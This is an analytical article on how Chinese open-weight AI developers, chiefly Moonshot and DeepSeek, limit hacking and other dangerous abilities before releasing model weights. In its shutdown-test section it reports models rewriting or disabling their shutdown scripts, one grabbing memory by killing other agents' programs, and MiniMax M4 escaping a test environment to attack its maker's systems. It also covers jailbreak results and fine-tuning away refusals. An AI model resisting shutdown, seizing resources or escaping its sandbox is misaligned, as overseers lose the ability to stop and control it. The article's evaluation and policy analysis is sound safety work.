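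Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of Moonshot's response. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything.

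The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the curbs | 90.5% |

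The curbs doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the gain from further training. The released model is still far better at these tasks than the one that had worried British and American testers in July. These percentages aren't comparable with ExploitBench results. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test is probably easier in some respects.

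Someone who downloads the model and has enough computing power could also try to train the missing skills back in. Descriptions of software flaws are public, and the model still has the general coding ability that hacking builds on.

Even so, Moonshot did what critics of open weights have long asked for. It measured a dangerous ability before release, changed the model because of the result and published the comparison. In July it had presented K3 as frontier intelligence for everyone and had not mentioned misuse in the launch post. By October it said it aimed not to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further with its open weights, as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

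Outside pressure may have contributed to Moonshot's decision to remove data. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have started removing the data before the proposal appeared, since retraining takes time, but it could have anticipated the rules. The US government had also been accusing the company of using banned Nvidia chips, which made a hacking scandal especially unwelcome.

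The curbs are in tension with Moonshot's claim, in the same announcement, that open models help defenders. Moonshot argued that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. If a model's skill at exploiting flaws helped defenders more than attackers, removing some of that skill would make people less safe. Moonshot evidently judged that attackers would gain more, at least from the highest levels of skill. That judgement is reasonable, and it means the case for openness depends on how capable the model is.

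Moonshot's limit is looser than it sounds because it is set relative to closed models. According to Maier, the company justified the release by stating that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Those models have filters and staff who can close accounts, safeguards that K3.1 Pro's weights lack. The curbs made more of a difference relative to other open models, moving K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to just below it. But Moonshot's stated aim doesn't require its models to stay behind other open models. It would also allow the company to publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos once Anthropic has a better one, even if Anthropic lets only a few hundred vetted organisations use it.

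## DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on releasing weights

Moonshot's curbs covered one model and one kind of danger. A month after Moonshot published that model's weights, DeepSeek announced rules for every model it might release. It posted a 12-page summary of the policy in the Transparency Center on its website on 3 December 2026. The summary repeats the case for openness that DeepSeek shares with Zhipu, and the company remains committed to open weights, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. But the more dangerous a model is compared with what others already offer, the more the policy requires DeepSeek to do before publishing the weights, and DeepSeek may decide not to publish some models at all.

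### How the policy works

DeepSeek will assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control. For each, according to 程, its staff must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's tendencies matter because a model that can deceive people may hardly ever try.

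The answer to the third question depends on how people get the model. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), DeepSeek therefore approves the hosted and downloadable versions separately and must test every candidate for open release without service safeguards. DeepSeek learned how much these safeguards matter from R1, which did far worse against jailbreaks without its filter. But this test only covers people who run the download unchanged, so a thorough tester should also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

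DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers. It does this separately for each risk area, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best in the world at something dangerous.

| Tier | How the model compares with others in that area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
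| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards strictly, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | Get the committee's approval and record a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

A red line is a risk that DeepSeek considers intolerable. The categories come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). For L2 models, DeepSeek must prefer safeguards that keep working after release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's servers would not.

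If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The people who test models must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. But the committee includes managers and product staff, who have reasons to want a release, and outside experts take part only when DeepSeek invites them.

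DeepSeek also promises to publish more about its tests. Every model card will have to confirm that the company assessed the model, list the risk areas, summarise the results (including any from outsiders) and explain the decision to release. This would be a clear improvement, since DeepSeek reportedly carried out an earlier evaluation of frontier risks without publishing the results (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). The company will also take reports of problems through a public contact channel, which Alibaba didn't appear to have for Qwen3.

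### How the tiers change over time

Suppose a single score measures how much a model could help with cyberattacks, and the best open-weight model scores 60 while the best closed model scores 80. Under these rules, a DeepSeek model scoring 58 would be L1, one scoring 70 would be L2, and one scoring 82 would be L3.

Suppose the model that scores 70 passes its red-line analysis and DeepSeek publishes it. The best open-weight model now scores 70. If another developer follows the same rules, its model that scores 69 is L1, though it would have been L2 before the release. The table continues the example.

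| What happens | Best open model | Best closed model | Next candidate | Its tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| DeepSeek publishes the 70 | 70 | 80 | 69 | L1 |
| A rival publishes a 78 without a red-line analysis | 78 | 80 | 77 | L1 |
| Closed developers reach 95 | 78 | 95 | 82 | L2 |

Treating the 69 as L1 is reasonable in terms of marginal risk, since an attacker who can download the 70 gains little from a slightly weaker model. The main exception is a model that is much cheaper to run. Many more attackers could run a 69 that fits on one graphics card than a 70 that needs 64 accelerators. 刘 describes the tiers as a comparison of capabilities, which would miss this difference, but 程 describes L1 in terms of risk, which could include it.

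A test based only on marginal risk would also let the best open model go from 60 to 80 through many small steps that each add little risk.

DeepSeek's red-line analysis is meant to stop its own open models from crossing the red line through a series of small improvements. Any DeepSeek model that matches or beats the best open model is at least L2, however small the improvement, and has to pass the analysis. If the red line were a score of 75, DeepSeek could publish a model that scored 70 and later one that scored 74, but not one that scored 76. This works only if DeepSeek bases the line on how much harm a model could do and doesn't raise it whenever a competitor releases a better model.

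The protection is much weaker when another developer publishes the best open model, because the least careful developer then in effect sets DeepSeek's standard. In the third row of the table, a rival has published a model scoring 78 without doing any analysis. DeepSeek's model scores 77, which is above the red line, but it counts as L1, so it needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval.

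DeepSeek might still stop the release, because its risk estimates must include a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, and the ban on releases with unacceptable risk applies to every tier. But the people most likely to notice the problem wouldn't be required to check for it. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, regardless of what others have already published.

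The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. When closed developers reach 95, a model that scores 82 drops from L3 to L2 without becoming any safer. The reverse happens if American companies slow down. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. A longer pause would let DeepSeek catch up, so more of its models would fall under its strictest rule. If DeepSeek keeps its promise, American restraint would then lead DeepSeek to show some as well.

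### Which test decides the tier

Real models don't have a single danger score, so the tier can depend on which test is used. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is an example. DeepSeek's rules don't apply to it, but its model card gives enough results to work out where it would have fallen among the models Zhipu compared.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tier for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% | L3 |
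| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% | L2 |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed within six hours, out of 869) | 130 | 247 | 293 | L2 |

GLM-5.3 had reached the closed frontier on CyberGym but was well behind it on the other two tests. Zhipu ran CyberGym's 1,507 tasks once, which gives a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way. GLM-5.3 led Fable 5 by only 0.7 points, so chance alone could have moved it from L2 to L3.

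Fable 5 also routes some requests to a weaker model, so its scores may understate what it could do without safeguards. Using such scores to represent the frontier makes L3 easier to reach, which errs on the side of caution.

A developer that wants to avoid the stricter tiers could choose tests on which its model does badly. Developers are usually tempted to choose tests on which their models do well. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 looked competitive with leading American models on the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, but did worse on some tests that the report left out. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek could also commit to the tests for its tiers in advance, and publish the list.

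### The shutdown test

The policy came a week after Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which examined a model whose weights DeepSeek had published in August. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and did not let DeepSeek revise or veto the findings. Concordia is not a complete outsider, however, because it helped write the framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines.

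The result that attracted the most attention concerned shutdown scripts, the small programs meant to stop the model. In the relevant cases, V4 Pro rewrote these scripts to avoid being shut down 40% of the time without service safeguards and 12% of the time with them. Even the lower rate is a concern for anyone who relies on such a script to stop a misbehaving AI agent.

Concordia AI advises caution about the result because the model often recognised that it was taking this kind of test. That could distort the figure in either direction. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, or it might treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle and do something it wouldn't do in ordinary work.

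A separate test suggests that instructions strongly affect whether a model resists shutdown. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covered an evaluation by Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports the group's finding that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash disabled its shutdown script in 39% of tests when it received only a warning that it would be stopped. The figure fell to between 2% and 2.6% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

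This makes persistence in finishing the task a more likely explanation than a general resistance to being stopped. That is somewhat reassuring, because an instruction is easy to add. But everyone who runs a downloaded copy has to know to add it, and V4.1-Flash sometimes shut down other agents' programs to get more memory for itself.

The danger here is an accident rather than misuse, so honest users have good reason to add safeguards and install a better version. Concordia AI's jailbreak results are more relevant to misuse. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreaks that adapted to its defences. The hosted service's safeguards, which people who download the weights don't get, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, and by the most for biological risks.

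V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open models in every area Concordia tested, so it would apparently have been rated L1 in all of them under the new policy. DeepSeek could then have published it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though it rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases.

DeepSeek's staff would still have had to ask about the model's tendencies in the ordinary assessment. But the tiers mainly reflect a model's capabilities, and Concordia warns that a less capable model isn't necessarily less risky to use. A poor result on a test like this one should put a model in L2 for loss of control even if its abilities are unremarkable.

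Concordia's results also came too late to inform the release. DeepSeek released the weights on 13 August, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), and the results came out 15 weeks later. If DeepSeek wants outside results to inform its decisions, it will have to give testers access before release.

### Limits at other companies

Zhipu had tried something like this with GLM-5.3. According to Axios, it held back the weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Zhipu presented the release as help for defenders and wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". It reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel.

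Zhipu's model card calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios reports that Zhipu deliberately trained the model on practice cyber tasks. Both accounts can be true if the training worked better than Zhipu planned, although "emergent" makes the result sound more accidental than it was.

Two weeks is a short head start, because if people repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every three months, they repair about 10% in two weeks. The delay is more useful for finding a serious problem with the model itself, since Zhipu could still have cancelled the release if it had found one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. Zhipu acknowledged that it could no longer control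 how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is trying to separate the dangerous abilities from the rest. It launched M4, which has 2.74 trillion weights, on the day DeepSeek's policy appeared. MiniMax describes M4 as the best Chinese and open model on most of the tasks it examined. In testing, M4 broke modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks. It also escaped from a test environment and attacked MiniMax's own systems, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

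MiniMax responded by reducing some of these abilities in the public version. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a separate Cyber edition will go only to approved security research institutions, and the company promises to publish the public version's weights after internal and outside safety tests. How well the reduction works will depend on whether MiniMax kept the model from learning these abilities or only trained it to refuse to use them.

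Ma reports that institutions must also be in China to get M4's full abilities. This fits badly with the claims that open weights help defenders everywhere and spread power. A Brazilian bank, for example, would get a weaker model than approved Chinese researchers would. Anthropic and OpenAI use much the same system of verified access. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Chinese commentators criticised American closed models for shutting out defenders. MiniMax may have made the right decision, but if so, the American companies' approach deserves more credit than those commentators gave it.

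Alibaba went further with Qwen4-Max by removing attack data from its training and keeping the weights closed. Ma also reports new restrictions at Tencent, but gives no details by which to judge them. Most of these companies announced limits for a particular model when they launched it, whereas DeepSeek has committed itself in advance. This makes it harder for DeepSeek to invent a safety reason for a decision that is really about revenue.

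### Government pressure

The companies didn't adopt these limits entirely on their own initiative. The Commerce Ministry had held talks about foreign access to the best Chinese models, and the government proposed its new export controls on AI hacking tools in October. Concordia AI's newsletter summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight", but they still give a company good reason to check a model's hacking capabilities before releasing it worldwide. In September, the newsletter had reported warnings from China's AI regulator about loss of control and the use of AI in biology, both of which DeepSeek's policy covers.

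Chinese scholars have also proposed tiers, including one that would keep the most sensitive models in China, as Cheung and Wang describe. DeepSeek's tiers are similar, but they leave the decision to DeepSeek. A company that expects regulation has an interest in showing that regulation is unnecessary. MiniMax's Cyber edition already looks like the scholars' tier for the most sensitive models.

### Has the industry conceded the argument?

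Critics of open weights could reasonably say that Chinese companies have accepted their main point. DeepSeek's default is not to publish the weights of a model at the closed frontier, and it makes publication harder as a model becomes more dangerous. If openness by itself made models safer, publishing weights would improve safety most for the most dangerous models, since they most need outside inspection and are the most useful to defenders.

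Supporters can answer that these rules make openness easier to defend. Liu Wei, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma that the changes were "not an abandonment of open sourcing" but stricter conditions for frontier systems. A company that has refused to publish a model can better answer people who want to ban open weights altogether. The policy also lets staff weigh the benefits to defenders, who can run the model locally and use it to build new safety tools. Even an L3 model can be published if the safety margin is large enough.

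Critics of open weights are right that publishing them can do more harm than good, and DeepSeek has accepted this. It hasn't accepted that this is true of today's open models, and its lenient treatment of L1 assumes that releasing them does more good than harm. Supporters may be right about that for most models. The two sides still disagree about how capable a model must be before the harm exceeds the benefit, which is a much more useful question than whether openness is safe in general.

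So far the concession has barely restricted DeepSeek. V4 Pro would apparently have been L1, so the policy wouldn't have required much more than the ordinary assessment. But V4.1-Flash could well have counted as L2 for cyberattacks, because it did far better than Kimi K3 and slightly better than the released K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's October test of exploiting software flaws. The policy will be tested more seriously when a DeepSeek model first reaches L3, because the company will then have to choose between caution and the publicity of releasing the best model in the world.

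### What nobody can enforce

The policy is voluntary. DeepSeek wrote it, interprets it and can change it, and it gives no outsider the power to block a release. 刘 doubts that companies in such a competitive industry will keep their promises when safety conflicts with profit. The red lines also rely on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, which leaves plenty of room for decisions that suit DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margins for its most capable models.

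The terms of use are even weaker. 程 reports that DeepSeek's licences and acceptable-use terms will cover all the kinds of harm in the policy. But V4 Pro 0813 came with the MIT licence, which doesn't forbid any of these harms, and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek is keeping this licence. A stricter licence would also be hard to enforce.

DeepSeek will also keep tracking reports and research on models it has already released. If it discovers that it put a model in the wrong tier, it can warn people and publish a better version, but it can't withdraw the old one. This is a strong reason to be more careful when the evidence is uncertain, especially about biological weapons, where a mistake could do far more harm than a delay.

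Outsiders can check DeepSeek's decisions to publish weights more easily than its decisions to withhold them. If a model card describes a published model as weak at biology, anyone with the hardware can run the model without DeepSeek's filters and test that claim. An embarrassing result might do more to keep the company honest than its own committee. When DeepSeek keeps a model closed, it may have found a serious danger, or it may simply want to sell access. Outsiders can't tell which unless it publishes the test results or lets someone independent repeat the tests.
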